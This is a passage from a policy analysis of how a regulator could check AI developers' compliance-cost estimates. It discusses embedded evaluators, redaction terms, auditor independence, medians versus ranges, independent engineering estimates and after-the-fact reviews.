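Critics told NPR that OpenAI had promised more in September, when Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of access and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

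None of these arrangements covers compliance costs, but extending them wouldn't be difficult in principle. For its report on Anthropic's pace of research, METR reviewed data on headcount and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An evaluator with the same access could look up how many people work on safety tests and how long the tests take. That would catch a false figure or one from an unusual year, and might reveal a cheaper method that the company hadn't mentioned.

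An evaluator working inside several companies could also compare their figures without revealing them to competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An agency could ask for a similar statement about a cost estimate.

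The redaction terms would largely determine how much of a cost report could be published. The categories Anthropic can redact include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Staff hours don't obviously fit any of those. But METR published its November reviews of Anthropic under an older right to redact anything that wasn't public, and OpenAI's terms with Transluce are almost as broad. Under either set of terms, a company could remove every hour and invoice from a cost report.

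Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't turn them away. A developer that disliked an evaluator's cost findings could decline to renew the arrangement. The SAFE AI draft would come closer to the banking model because it would put government evaluators inside the companies.

Evaluators have interests too. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture would gain from a law requiring such evaluation, so it might have a reason to make the requirement look affordable.

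Anthropic's share of that investment is at least $200 million a year, about 67 times the $3 million of outside auditing in the earlier hypothetical example. The money is for building capacity, a much larger project than a yearly audit. Anthropic also plans to spend it without a rule, and on that baseline none of it would count as a cost of the rule. An opponent of an audit rule could still quote the $200 million as the cost of outside evaluation.

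### Auditors by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The White House published the deadlines on December 3, the day officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies.

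Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors will look at safety, not costs, but their contracts will show what an outside audit costs. An agency could ask both the auditors and the developers for these prices and compare their answers.

Auditors may report what a company wants to hear if the company chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants, published in 2013. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a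 plant met the pollution limit. A US agency could use the same design to audit developers' cost figures, with developers paying into a fund and the agency choosing the auditor.

The supply of experts who can check developers' figures is a problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out California's SB 53, argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves show how easily such experts end up working for developers, though they don't make the pair's work on the report biased.

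### Rules for the analysis itself

Without access to a company, an agency could still publish the source of every figure in its analysis, whether that source would gain or lose from the rule, and whether the figure is a record or a forecast. California's economists did part of this by giving the source of their hour estimates, which BIS didn't do for its estimate of 5,000 hours. Labeling figures this way takes little work and helps expose cases where several commenters have repeated one company's number, but it doesn't show whether the number is right.

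Agencies could also use ranges instead of single numbers, but a developer can easily manipulate the ends of a range. If five developers would need 8,000, 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 hours, and the last one reports 36,000, the top of the range triples.

| Method | Honest reports | With one inflated report |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10,000 | 14,800 |
| Midpoint of the range | 10,000 | 22,000 |
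| Median (the middle report) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

One exaggeration more than doubles the midpoint but doesn't affect the median. But if the fifth developer really did need 36,000 hours, using the median for all five would give a total of 50,000 hours when the true total was 74,000. The median is also unreliable if three of the five exaggerate. An agency should therefore publish all three results and find out why one developer's figure is so different.

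Independent engineering estimates avoid the companies' figures altogether. When the EPA was setting greenhouse gas standards for cars, it paid an engineering firm to take vehicles apart and price the components, so it didn't have to rely only on what carmakers said. An agency could similarly run the required AI tests on a model with public weights and record the staff time and computing cost. This would catch a false or unrepresentative figure for the tests, but it wouldn't measure the time a developer's lawyers and managers spent on the results or the cost of a delayed release.

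Independent estimates can also be wrong, as those of OSHA's consultants were for vinyl chloride and cotton dust. An independent estimate is most useful for comparison with the industry's, since the agency can then investigate any large gap between the two.

### Checking the forecast afterwards

A rule could require the agency to compare its forecast with actual costs after two or three years. Only this check could eventually expose all five forms of manipulation, and developers that expect it have a reason to be more careful with their figures. The agency would have to record what developers already did, and ask them to log their hours, before the rule took effect. Otherwise it would later face the same argument about the baseline.

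US agencies have a mixed record of carrying out such reviews. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required them to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses within ten years of issuing them. In 2011 President Obama told agencies to plan broader reviews of their existing rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2014 that 22 agencies had planned more than 650 reviews and had completed 246, fewer than four in ten, by August 2013, although some of the others weren't due yet. More than 90 percent of the completed reviews led the agency to change or clarify a rule.

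Most of those reviews looked for outdated or burdensome requirements and didn't test whether the original cost estimate was right. Researchers at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center examined major rules proposed in 2014 and found that agencies generally weren't planning to evaluate them later.

A stronger version would make the rule expire if the agency didn't review it. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted such a policy for most of its rules in January 2021, but withdrew it in 2022 before it took effect. An expiry date would give opponents of a frontier AI rule a reason to obstruct the review, for instance by sending their data late. It might be better to make the agency publish an explanation for any review it missed.

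Developers would also supply much of the data for the review. A company that had forecast 20,000 hours of compliance work could reach that total by logging unrelated work. The agency could limit this by checking a few timesheets at random.

### Whether opposing submissions cancel out

An agency could rely on the rule's supporters and opponents to check each other's figures. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker can learn the truth from interested parties if they have opposing interests, all hold the relevant facts and can prove them. The second condition doesn't hold for frontier AI, because the rule's supporters don't have developers' timesheets.

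If an agency can't check the facts, averaging developers' and campaigners' estimates is unlikely to cancel out their errors. Suppose compliance really takes 10,000 hours. If developers claim 20,000 and campaigners claim 5,000, the average is 12,500. If developers claim 40,000 instead, the average rises to 22,500. Averaging therefore rewards whichever side exaggerates more, and developers have more room to exaggerate because campaigners can't claim less than zero.

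Checking developers' figures takes money as well as data. Industry had far more early contact with the EPA over its air-toxics rules than public interest groups did. In California, the Chamber of Commerce paid consultants to check the state's analysis, while the consumer groups did not. But even well-funded opponents can't easily find a mistake in a number that only the other side has.

In 1975, Congress let the FTC cover the expenses of people who had something to contribute to a rulemaking but couldn't afford to take part. Congress later ended the program, after business groups complained that the commission was funding its own supporters. When they set electricity prices, many states instead have a public advocate's office represent consumers, and the office can demand the utility's cost data. A similar office could examine AI developers' figures under a protective order, but it would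 be biased toward low cost estimates, so the agency would have to check its work too.

### When checking isn't worth it

Checking developers' figures may cost more than the rule itself. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, that is $165,000, and doing the same for five developers would cost $825,000. BIS's reporting rule would have cost about $750,000 a year at the same wage, if BIS's estimate of hours was right.

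It therefore makes sense to check only the figures that could change the decision. In the earlier worked example, the staff hours barely affected the total, but whether developers lost sales or only postponed them affected it a great deal. An agency with one investigator should have that person study what customers do when a release is late. It could take the staff hours from a quick survey and publish them with a warning.

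Developers also have a legitimate reason to resist disclosure. An agency that collected five companies' training plans, staffing and security arrangements would be an attractive target for spies. Federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets, but that penalty doesn't protect the data from hackers. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect. An agency can reduce the danger by collecting only what it needs. To estimate the cost of an audit, for example, it needs the invoice and the hours but not the audit's findings.

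Finally, an agency that expects exaggeration may stop believing accurate reports of high cost. Industry's warnings are sometimes at least partly right, as the smelters' were about OSHA's lead rule. Suppose two developers each report needing 20,000 hours, but one really needs only 10,000. If the agency halves both figures, its total is 20,000 hours, a third below the true 30,000. Accepting both figures would have made the total a third too high. Halving them also teaches the honest developer to report double next time.

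An agency that wants its rule to pass may check high cost figures closely and accept low ones unchecked. Even if every correction is accurate, the total will be too low, because the agency has corrected only the overestimates. It can avoid this by choosing which figures to check before it knows whether they would raise or lower the estimate, and by applying the same tests to its own numbers and to those from the rule's supporters.
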